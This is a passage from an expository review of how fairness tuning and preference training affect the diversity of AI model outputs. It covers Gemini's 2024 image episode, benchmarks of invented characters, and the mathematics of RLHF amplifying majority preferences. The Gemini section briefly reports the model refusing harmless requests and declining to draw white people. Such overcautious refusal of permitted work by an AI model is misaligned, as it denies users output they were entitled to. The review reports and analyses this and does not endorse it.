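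Pan and colleagues did not test KnowBias on the sets about law, occupations or religious populations, so whether it preserves facts about groups is unknown. It might not, because their full list of question topics includes "career", and the expected answer to whether gender influences it is "no". Amplifying that answer could make a model less likely to state that women are overrepresented in nursing.

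Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think that models often have the awareness but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They had models first decide whether a situation calls for equal or different treatment, and then answer the question. They tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four normative sets, and this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations. In nearly all 40, it beat a prompt that only defined the two principles, so the gain does not come just from telling models that differences can be legitimate.

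This suggests that on normative questions, models mostly lose range in their default answers, which a better prompt can recover. Zhang and colleagues excluded the descriptive sets because a wrong answer there may come from missing facts. On the normative sets, when the researchers corrected a model's first step in the two-step method, its final answer did not always improve and sometimes got worse.

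## Who appears when a model invents a character

Detoxification and debiasing remove material from a model's output, while other fairness interventions are meant to widen the range of people it portrays when a prompt doesn't specify who should appear. But these interventions can also replace one fixed portrayal with another, or override a user who wanted someone specific.

### Google's image generator in 2024

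In early February 2024, Google's Gemini app began generating images of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that it seemed to refuse to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google paused the feature on 22 February, and Morris (2024) reported that day that critics including Elon Musk were calling the company "woke".

A day later, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for prompts that "should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless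 requests.

Both faults reduced the range of pictures users could get. A request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's own examples, specifies exactly who should appear, and a request for German soldiers of the 1940s is almost as specific. In its account, Google attributes the historical errors to a fairness intervention, but it doesn't identify which part of the tuning caused the refusals or give any measurements. The pictures came from a separate image model, Imagen 2, so the incident is not direct evidence about language models.

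### Thirty chief executives

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined the characters that language models invent. Its benchmark, AP-Bench, consists of 51,840 short English texts by six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each text is a story or character sketch about a doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive or cleaner in one of twelve places, including the United States, Nigeria and China. Half the prompts did not mention demographics, and the other half required the model to choose and state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Each model answered every prompt 30 times.

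When the researchers asked for a chief executive in the United States, between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Even the lowest figure, 23 of 30, is unlikely to be due to chance, because a model that chose women half the time would produce 23 or more only about 0.3% of the time.

Judging whether these shares are too high requires a benchmark. Women are 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split would make them 50%. All six models exceeded all three figures, so the choice of benchmark changes only the size of the excess. The choice matters more for nurses. If every nurse a model invents is a woman, its output is 12 points above the workforce share of 88% but about 50 points above the share among residents.

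Matching the US population and representing every category equally would require almost the same gender mix among characters but very different racial mixes. Pacific Islanders are 0.19% of the US population, but equal shares would make them one in eight characters, because the census table that Zheng and colleagues use has eight racial categories.

To compare a model's shares q with a target P, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each is from their average m:

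JSD(q, P) = ½ KL(q ‖ m) + ½ KL(P ‖ m), where m = (q + P) / 2

The divergence score, calculated with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. When the prompt required all four attributes, the models' average divergence from the resident population on race, religion and sexual orientation was between 0.508 and 0.606. Random variation alone would give at most about 0.033. Scoring the same texts against equal shares for every category, instead of the population's shares, changed the score for a given prompt by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, so a large part of any such score depends on the target.

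The highest divergences were for sexual orientation, at 0.78 to 0.93. Between 94% and 98% of people in the six countries tested are straight, so scores this high are possible only if most of the characters were not straight. Asking for demographics may have caused much of this, since writers seldom state that a character is straight. When the prompts did not mention demographics, the texts rarely stated a character's race, religion or orientation, and only gender appeared often enough to measure.

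### Four steps to a target

Population data show who lives or works somewhere, but not who should appear in a story. Zheng and colleagues argue that an evaluator has to take four steps to get from one to the other:

1. State what the test counts and for what use. AP-Bench counts how often each kind of person appears in a role across many texts, for ordinary present-day characters.
2. Decide whose representation counts, and defend the choice. The researchers chose the residents of the place named in the prompt.
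3. Divide the shares among those people. Giving every resident equal weight makes each group's target its share of the population, whatever the job. Giving every category equal weight favours members of small groups, and splitting a category in two increases its members' total share.
4. Choose the categories and the data, such as census tables, that turn the rule into numbers.

Even then, Zheng and colleagues do not call distance from the target unfair. That would also require the premises that unfairness is distance from a fully justified target and that their target is close enough to one.

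The second step is the most open to dispute. Zheng and colleagues argue against using job-holders as the benchmark because the share of women among chief executives results partly from schooling, barriers to promotion and discrimination. Accurate workforce data do not show that fiction should reproduce that share, and a story can portray the job correctly whoever holds it. An evaluator who wants the 33% has to defend matching the workforce as a goal. Zheng and colleagues accept that goal for workforce simulations and historical reconstructions, which would include Gemini's soldiers.

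But the prompt names a job as well as a place. Zheng and colleagues assume that the place identifies the relevant population and the job only limits what the character does, though they acknowledge that the prompt's wording does not entail this. Someone writing a realistic hospital drama could reasonably take "a nurse in the United States" to mean one of the country's actual nurses, and find a cast with equal numbers of men and women unconvincing. The resident population also includes children, who cannot hold any of the six jobs.

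Zheng and colleagues' main positive argument is that treating an identity as incompatible with a role needs justification. This is a strong objection to a model that never writes about male executives, but much weaker support for the exact figure of 49.8%. A model that made a third of its executives women would not be treating women as incompatible with the job. A minimum share for every group would satisfy the argument equally well, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule could rank the models differently.

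Comparing characters with all residents is therefore a reasonable choice for open-ended fiction, but not the only one. The finding about chief executives holds whether the comparison is with residents or with people who hold the job, so it is stronger evidence of a skew than an all-female set of nurses would be.

### One default in place of another

There is nothing wrong with a single story about a woman who runs a company, and its reader may welcome the break from a stereotype. The loss of variety shows only across many answers to the same prompt. If a model switches from writing only about male executives to writing only about female ones, its effective number of genders stays at 1. The number is about 1.7 when 77% of the executives are women and about 1.9 when 33% are. By this measure, the male-dominated workforce is more varied than the output of any of the six models.

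On the AP-Bench prompts that did not mention demographics, the models' gender scores ranged from 0.116 for Gemini to 0.291 for GPT-5.6. A model that always gave one gender to each combination of job and place would score about 0.31, so GPT-5.6 came close to doing this.

In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues varied how much they asked for in the prompt. The table gives the share of women among nurses, engineers and chief executives in four countries.

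| Model | Gender not mentioned | Prompt asks for gender only | Prompt asks for all four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 48% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 57% | 79% | 86% |

Asking Gemini to state the character's gender brought the share of women among its characters close to half, while asking Claude to do so made no difference. The share also varied with language in a preliminary test of a DeepSeek model, where 68% of characters were women with English prompts and 43% with Chinese ones. A default measured with one English prompt may therefore not hold for other users.

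van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, found the same uniformity in more than a million short profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000. In the typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek and Mistral had the same gender. GPT-4 gave the more common gender to 99% of its profiles and Gemini to 89%.

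The default sometimes went against the stereotype. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender among the characters was the opposite of that in the workforce, and in 20 of those cases most characters were women. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, compared with 15% in the workforce. Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were still overwhelmingly male. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* found a similar pattern in ten models, which gave women 65% to more than 80% of the roles overall but kept a few occupations male.

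The results for race show that correcting the representation of one group does not ensure variety. Averaged over the four models, the share of white workers was 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce, and the share of Black workers was 9 points below. Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. The gap for Black workers is proportionally severe because they make up a small share of most occupations. Gemini came close to the workforce in overall racial variety, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic. Fewer than 1% of all profiles listed more than one race for a person.

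Equal numbers of men and women don't show how varied the characters within each group are. When Gadhia and colleagues specified the character's gender, post-training made stories about men more varied at every stage. It had a smaller effect on stories about women after SFT and no significant effect at later stages.

### What could have caused the new default

AP-Bench tests only finished models, so it cannot show whether fairness work, helpfulness tuning or the original training text made the chief executives women. The worker profiles have the same limitation. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that safety interventions overcorrected in some models, and cite reports that Google tuned Gemini for diversity. They also point out that models from companies in three countries show similar patterns, which suggests a common source such as web text.

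In Olmo 3, the odds of a female character rose at every stage of post-training. But Gadhia and colleagues found that the base model already made workers female more often than US labour statistics would predict in nearly all of 84 occupations, so part of the skew came before post-training. The SFT data contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations in the main experiment appear there more often with men, so simple imitation of those examples would not produce the increase.

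Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a hiring task. They tested 29 models on 177 US occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two résumés that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Unlike a story prompt, this task has a clear standard, since two candidates who differ only in gender should have the same chance of being chosen.

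To separate the effect of identity from that of qualifications, the researchers fitted this equation to the choices between candidates i and j:

ln [P(i) / P(j)] = Σ β × (difference in group) + Σ δ × (difference in qualifications) + order effect

A positive β means belonging to the group helps a candidate. For the 20 instruction-tuned models, β was 0.119 for women, 0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. With a β of 0.119, a woman would beat an otherwise identical man about 53% of the time. In experiments with human employers, by contrast, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and disabled applicants received 41% fewer than those without a disability.

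Ten of the instruction-tuned models had a matching base model. Between the base and tuned versions, the advantage for women grew by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, while the penalty for disabled candidates grew by 152%. But the base models hardly responded to anything in the résumés, and tuning also raised the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%. Much of the increase may therefore come from the models learning to do the task at all. Relative to qualifications, gender and race gained some weight in the tuned models, and disability lost some.

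The comparison links the change to post-training as a whole. To look for a more specific cause, Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples from the data used to tune Olmo 3. Similar shares mentioned gender (5.8%), race (5.1%) and disability (4.6%), but examples containing arguments for the group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This is consistent with the idea that models learn from fairness-related examples to favour the groups defended in them. Testing this would require retraining a model without those examples or with more about disability.

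Inventing a character is a different task from choosing between two people already described, so a model's hiring preference also does not determine who appears in its stories. Nearly all the tuned models in the hiring study favoured Black candidates, yet Black workers were scarce in the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected.

### Rewarding a set instead of a single image

Since uniformity is a property of many outputs together, a reward that scores each output alone cannot detect it. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, trained image models with a reward for a whole set. An automatic classifier scores each image from 0 to 1 on every category d, such as a perceived race. The reward for a set of k images takes the best score in each category and adds them up:

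reward = Σ_d max over images i of r_d(i)

An image gets credit in a category only for how much it improves on the other images there, so another picture of a well-covered group adds little.

Suppose there are five categories, and every image clearly belongs to one of them. A model that draws only white people covers one category in every set of five images. A model that draws all five categories equally often covers an average of 5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 3.4. Onoda and colleagues proved that equal shares give the highest expected reward. With sets of one image, both models score 1, so the reward does not favor variety.

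The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 prompts for an unspecified person and tested it on 200 prompts about occupations, with 16 images each. They measured balance with a score that is 1 when all D categories are equally common and 0 when only one appears:

balance = 1 − Σ_d |p_d − 1/D| / [2(1 − 1/D)]

Balance across five perceived races, measured by a classifier not used in training, rose from 0.494 to 0.771. A rival method that rewarded images from rarer categories reached 0.561, and scoring every image separately reached 0.521. Automatic ratings of image quality and prompt match stayed level or rose slightly. On another image model, FLUX.1-dev, the balance score rose from 0.387 to 0.581. All the trained versions of a model started from the same point and differed only in how the reward assigned credit, so the wider default range clearly comes from the new reward.

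However, the balance score combines images from all 200 occupations, so a model could score well by drawing every chef as Asian and every plumber as Latino. Results for single prompts were less impressive. The share of 16-image batches containing all five categories rose from 9% before training to 19% afterwards. It would be 86% for a model that chose the group for each image at random with equal probability.

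Training can also worsen the balance for some prompts. FLUX.1-dev drew too many people of one gender for prompts about an unspecified person and too many of the other for prompts about occupations, so training on unspecified-person prompts did not improve gender balance on occupation prompts. A correction could produce a new skew this way, though nobody has shown that this happened with the chief executives.

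Onoda and colleagues chose equal shares as their target in advance, without giving the kind of argument that Zheng and colleagues call for. They acknowledge that a uniform target is unsuitable when the context implies a particular group, as it did for Gemini's soldiers. Their method cannot create a kind of person that the original model never draws, and they have not tested it on stories.

Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, leave the model unchanged and select from its outputs. The user chooses a target distribution of attributes, and the method does not determine which target is right. The procedure draws attributes at random from that target, queries the model until it has an output matching each draw, and returns those outputs. This corrects how often each group appears but leaves the variety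 within each group as the model produced it.

Selection requires many stories when the default is nearly uniform. If a model makes 1% of its chief executives men, a user needs an average of 100 stories to get one about a man. Asking for a man directly would usually take fewer, but Jiang and colleagues note that models sometimes ignore such a request. If the model never writes about a man without being asked, selection cannot help.

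## Why preference tuning favours the majority's answer

Preference tuning can make a model's answers more alike even when the training data have nothing to do with fairness or social groups. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this effect on a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to summarize Reddit posts. One version had only SFT, on about 120,000 posts with their summaries. Another had SFT followed by RLHF, with a reward model trained on about 64,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two summaries. The raters were judging quality, so any loss of variety came from tuning for usefulness rather than from a fairness intervention.

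Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Kirk and colleagues measured variety per prompt, among the 16 summaries of one post, and across prompts, among single summaries of the 500 posts. Variety per prompt was much lower after RLHF than after SFT alone, whether measured by the number of distinct word sequences or by the distance between embeddings. Variety across prompts fell much less, but the fall still suggests that the model drifted towards one way of writing, whatever the post was about. Five sizes of another model, OPT, showed the same pattern. A score based on contradictions between summaries hardly changed, so the summaries did not become more consistent in what they asserted.

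The reward model alone did not cause the loss of variety across prompts. When the researchers used it only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the unchanged SFT model, variety across prompts stayed level or rose on the first two measures. Despite this loss, the RLHF model wrote better summaries than the SFT model, even of news articles, which it had not trained on.

On a second task, following general instructions, initial tests found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues think their measures may be at fault, because they suit single sentences better than long answers. The RLHF model also wrote longer answers, which can distort the scores. The result therefore leaves open whether RLHF narrowed the answers on this task.

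### From a small majority to near certainty

RLHF rewards a model for answers that raters would like and penalizes it for moving away from the model it started as, which helps to keep its text fluent. Let π be the tuned model's probabilities, π₀ the starting model's and r(y) the reward for answer y. Training tries to maximize:

objective = average of r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL again measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. To find the best possible π, define a new distribution, with Z chosen so that its probabilities add up to one:

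π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for π₀ and substituting it into the objective gives:

objective = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and KL is never below zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. DPO has the same optimum. For any two answers A and B, the optimum gives:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

The rewards come from raters' choices. Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, which links the share p of raters who prefer A to the difference in reward:

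p / (1 − p) = exp(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. The right-hand side is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the odds of A after tuning are 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

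*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves a version of this result and reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often a perfectly tuned model would give answer A if it started out equally likely to give A or B.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
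| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Kirk and colleagues used a β of 0.05. Values of β from different studies are comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Some papers also define β as the inverse of the penalty's weight, so a large β means a weak penalty.

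Slocum and colleagues argue that this process would make a model choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if people hardly care which it uses. The table suggests a smaller effect when β is 0.1, at the upper end of its usual range. If 51% of raters prefer one word, the model uses that word only 60% of the time. For the other word to nearly disappear, the majority must be clearer or the penalty very weak.

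Preference tuning can make an answer rare even if the starting model usually gave it. If the starting model gave B 90% of the time and 60% of raters preferred A, tuning with β = 0.1 would reduce B to about 13% of answers.

### How a minority's wording can disappear

Suppose a developer collects ratings on short introductions to a person. Of the raters, 60% prefer "a person with autism" and 40%, including most of the autistic raters, prefer "an autistic person". Nobody finds either wording offensive, and every rater's vote counts equally. If the model used both phrases equally often before tuning and β is 0.1, the tuned model will write "an autistic person" in about 2% of its introductions, even though the developer has not banned the phrase.

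The effect is similar with more than two answers. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 55% of people think the best way to reduce income inequality is to raise the minimum wage, while 20% favour education, 15% a basic income and 10% a change in taxes. The effective number of answers is 3.2. If the rewards reflect the same shares and the starting model gives all four answers equal probability, tuning with β = 0.1 makes the model recommend the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time, and the effective number falls to almost exactly 1.

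*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that any answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But that probability can be too small to matter to a user. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the other answer appears about once in a million attempts.

The formula applies to each prompt separately. When a user asks for the phrase "autistic person", most raters would presumably prefer the reply that uses it, so tuning would favour the phrase for that prompt. Tuning can therefore remove a wording from a model's default range while leaving it in the reachable range.

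The same arithmetic applies to fairness data. If 60% of raters mildly prefer stories in which the chief executive is a woman, tuning could make nearly all the chief executives women. This could explain how a modest correction became a new uniform default in the models Zheng and colleagues tested, though their benchmark cannot confirm it.

Besides majority preference, raters' bias towards likely answers pushes models towards conventional ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reviews evidence that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If this bias adds α ln π₀(y) to the reward, the optimum raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. With α and β both at 0.1, the probabilities are squared, so an answer that was three times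 as common as another becomes nine times as common.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that a loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. In those cases, better training would make a model's answers less varied. They give two reasons, both of which follow from the formula for π*.

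When the penalty is weak, small differences in reward produce enormous differences in probability. With a penalty weight β of 0.001, which is reportedly common, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely.

Equal rewards cause a different problem. If a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1, the rewards cancel out and the correct answers stay in the same ratio as in the starting model. An answer that was rare among the correct ones stays rare, so a developer who wants more variety than the starting model had cannot get it by adjusting β, the strength of the penalty.

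GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Both numbers earned the same reward. They ran the test repeatedly with several penalty strengths, and in all but one of the ordinary runs the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

This loss is greater than the formula predicts, since the optimum would have kept some 2s. Kirk and colleagues also found that strengthening the penalty reduced variety per prompt further, when it should have kept the model closer to its more varied SFT version. The formula describes the result of perfect training, but real runs may stop before reaching it or settle on one answer by chance early on. The formula is good evidence that the objective favours concentration, but it doesn't reliably predict how much variety a particular model will lose.

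Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing the average reward and regards the penalty as a partial defence. The formula supports the second account on this point. Without any penalty, the best strategy would be to give only the highest-scoring answer, so the penalty preserves the remaining variety. Slocum and colleagues' more defensible claim is that a single setting controls how strongly the penalty rewards both variety and closeness to the starting model, so a developer who wants more of one has to accept more of the other.

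GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that all answers above a quality threshold become equally likely at the optimum. Among these answers, the rarer ones get a bonus that exactly offsets their rarity. With this change, many runs of the number test produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

The benefit was less clear on creative questions from real users. Ordinary reinforcement learning left a small Qwen model with 3.9 to 4.0 distinct kinds of answer per question, about the same as the 4.0 it started with. The two versions of the new method reached 4.1 and 4.6, and only the second gain is large compared with the margin of error. Both scored higher than ordinary training on a reward model not used in training, but neither improved the average distance between embeddings.

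The threshold would make the phrase "an autistic person" more common if its reward were high enough. But the method makes all acceptable answers equally common, so a phrase preferred by 2% of people would appear as often as one preferred by 60%, rather than in proportion to the number of people who prefer it.

### Answers on which people disagree

If raters at different companies have similar tastes, preference tuning would push the companies' models towards the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 real questions with no single right answer, such as requests for ideas, and found that each model repeats itself and that different models give similar answers. KQED reports that the team put 100 of the questions to 70 models, 50 times each. Metaphors, sentence structures and punctuation often matched between models from different companies.

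For each question, the researchers took the 50 most similar answers and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own style, all 50 should have come from one model. The average was about eight models, according to the blog post *The Hivemind of Language Models*. The post also cautions that embedding similarity responds strongly to phrasing and may overstate how alike the ideas are.

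The study tested finished models, so it cannot single out preference tuning or fairness training as the cause.

In a part of the study that bears more directly on preference tuning, Jiang and colleagues gathered 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each example, to see where tastes differed. Reward models and language models used as judges matched human ratings less well on answers that divided people, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

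The worked example above assumed that the reward model learns the 60/40 split correctly, but this finding suggests that reward models are least reliable on questions that divide people in this way. Their errors could make the majority's advantage larger or smaller, so the errors alone do not show that minorities lose more than the formula implies. Because of these errors, a developer cannot use the scores to tell how much people disagree.

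### Giving variety its own setting

Slocum and colleagues propose a method called soft preference learning, which splits the KL penalty into its two parts:

objective = average of r(y) + α × entropy of π − β × cross-entropy of π and π₀

The entropy term rewards variety. The cross-entropy term penalizes answers that the starting model would find unlikely. Setting α equal to β gives back the ordinary objective. In general, the odds between two answers become:

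π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)]^(β/α) × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/α)

With the earlier 60/40 split, equal starting chances and β at 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the share of the majority's answer from 98% to 88%. At α = 1, the share is 60%, the same as the share of raters who prefer that answer.

Soft preference learning resembles raising the temperature, but an ordinary temperature setting acts on one word at a time, so a few unlikely words can ruin a whole answer. Soft preference learning instead changes the probabilities of complete answers and keeps their order, so the best answers stay the most likely.

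Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model repeatedly wrote about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At a temperature of 1.4, its stories varied more but sometimes broke down into fragments of computer code. With α set to twice β, the doctors and relatives varied, and the stories had far fewer such errors. The researchers plotted three measures of variety against three of quality, and in all nine plots their method did at least as well as DPO with a higher temperature. More elaborate ways of sampling from the DPO model matched their method in three of the nine.

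Raising α to increase variety still lowered quality, and the best results came from values well below the one that would represent raters proportionally. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data is one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons, and much of that disagreement was probably error. If five people misread a question and fifteen do not, following the majority is a sensible way to remove the mistakes.

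A pair of votes looks the same whether the minority has made a mistake or has a different but reasonable taste. This makes fairness difficult, especially when safety is at stake. Suppose 10% of raters choose a harmful reply over a safe one, by accident or otherwise. With equal starting chances, ordinary tuning at β = 0.1 would produce the harmful reply about once in 3.5 billion answers, and proportional tuning once in ten. The amplification that removes a minority's wording also removes harmful answers. Slocum and colleagues' three main measures of quality did not include a separate test of safety, so their results do not show how far α can rise before harmful answers become a problem.

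### Putting the base model's answers back

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, keep DPO's objective and change the pairs of answers it learns from. They reason that an assistant cannot learn to prefer answers it no longer produces, so they take some of the answers from its base model. Their method, ReDiPO, has five steps:

1. The base model and the assistant each write 16 answers to an open-ended prompt.
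2. The assistant rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, keeping their content.
3. Another language model removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes those that score well below the assistant's average.
4. A program pairs answers with similar reward scores and marks as preferred the one that is less like all the other answers.
5. The assistant trains with ordinary DPO on the pairs with the largest differences in distinctiveness.

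Both answers in a pair are about equally good, so the training mainly teaches the model to prefer the less common one. The amplification is still strong, but it now favours unusual answers instead of popular ones.

The researchers used about 5,500 prompts and tested three models. The table gives the average number of distinct answers in ten attempts at a prompt.

| Model | Base model | Assistant | Assistant after ordinary DPO | Assistant after ReDiPO |
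|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 7.4 |

ReDiPO closed 55% to 72% of the gap between assistant and base model. When Samuel and colleagues asked for one style of combat sport, the Llama model trained with ordinary DPO named boxing in all ten answers. After ReDiPO, the model also named wrestling, judo, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and karate. Instructing the assistants to be diverse worked much less well.

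In tests on Olmo 3, when the researchers paired answers at random instead of by distinctiveness, the number of distinct answers was 5.8, close to where it started. When they left out the rewriting step, it was 6.6.

After training, the models complied with 2.9%, 8.3% and 19.2% of a standard set of harmful requests, slightly less often than before, although the differences are within the margin of error. The base models had complied with 41% to 55%. An alternative method that gives more weight to unusual human-written stories produced more variety in Qwen, with 6.8 distinct answers to ReDiPO's 5.9 on the same prompts. However, that model complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5%.

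General ability declined modestly and unevenly. Qwen's conversation score fell from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 10, and the rate at which Llama followed precise instructions, such as length limits, fell from 74% to 68%. Rewriting also lost some content. One of the researchers checked 30 rewritten answers per model and found that between 70% and 93% kept the original topic at least in part.

These results are strong evidence that preference tuning does not have to narrow a model. The same algorithm, applied to the same assistant, reduced or increased variety depending on which answers the pairs marked as better. The results tell us less about fairness. Samuel and colleagues counted distinct answers without checking whether each was acceptable, and their safety test covered requests such as those for cybercrime and harassment. A base model's forgotten answers may include not only sports but also stereotyped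 characters, and they did not test whether any of those characters came back.

### Imitating a range of people

Skobelev and colleagues take a more direct approach by training models with SFT on many people's answers to the same questions. SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its examples. If 40% of the examples say "an autistic person" and the model says it 2% of the time, SFT pushes the model towards 40%.

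The researchers measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched, then divided the model's rate by the rate for people. For three of four small assistants, answers to large social surveys typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After supervised fine-tuning on enough human answers, the ratio was close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models started with more variety than human programmers and others with less, and training moved both groups towards the human level.

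SFT therefore does not inherently reduce variety, but it can when its examples are uniform, and some versions of Olmo 3 lost most of their variety at that stage. Training a model to match the distribution of people's views also reproduces their prejudices, so a developer may prefer to choose the distribution, for example by setting how often the model takes each stance on a disputed question.

### When fairness to users changes variety

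A model can also favour the majority because a request leaves out what the user wants. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies this problem mathematically. In one example, an assistant plans a trip for someone who may belong to a group that likes expensive activities or a group that likes cheap ones, though individuals sometimes differ from their group. The assistant can ask about some activities, which tries the user's patience, and has to guess the rest.

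Fairness here means giving extra weight to the users whom the assistant serves worst, which is different from reducing stereotypes. An assistant that maximises only the total benefit infers which group the user probably belongs to and follows that group's preferences throughout. If one group is small, the assistant may ask no questions and give everyone the trip the majority prefers.

Park and colleagues proved that variety can rise and then fall as the weight on fairness increases. With some weight on the worst-served users, the assistant may ask more questions and mix the two kinds of activity. Different users then get different trips, so fairness and variety rise together. With extreme weight on those users, the burden of the questions outweighs their benefit, so the assistant stops asking. It then can't tell users apart and gives them all the same plan.

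The result depends on a simple model with two opposed groups and an assistant that knows exactly how common each taste is. The researchers also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and found that the best number of questions rose from four to all ten as the weight on fairness grew. It never fell again, because they had set the penalty for each question below the reward for a correct guess. They did not measure the variety of the guesses, so only the mathematics supports the predicted fall in variety.

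## Where the Olmo 3 models lost variety

A tuned model's answers can become more alike without losing anything a user would miss. Base models often respond to a question with irrelevant text or a fragment of code, and most measures count these failures as variety. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that such failures make up much of the variety lost in tuning. They attribute most of the rest to longer answers, in which a tuned model often combines views that its base model would have spread over several answers.

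### Several views in one answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model Overton-pluralistic if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. Lake and colleagues contrast this with distributional pluralism, the variety in a model's answers when it is asked the same question many times.

To test whether tuning exchanges one kind for the other, they used 434 short questions on disputed matters, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 broader ones, such as who is the greatest woman in history. They asked the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and its tuned counterpart, Llama 2 Chat, each question several times. On the disputed questions, the tuned model's answers were about eleven times as long. The average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 17% to 36%, so variety fell on this measure.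 GPT-4's helpfulness rating rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5.

The main test checked whether the tuned model had lost useful content. GPT-4 rated how fully the tuned model's answer to each question covered the content of the base model's answers, and how helpful each base answer was. The tuned model usually covered the helpful base answers, and the content it missed came mostly from unhelpful ones.

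Lake and colleagues also sorted the answers to the disputed questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model usually took one side. Llama 2 Chat presented both sides far more often, and its stance changed less from one answer to the next. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* therefore describes the change as a shift between two kinds of pluralism rather than an overall reduction.

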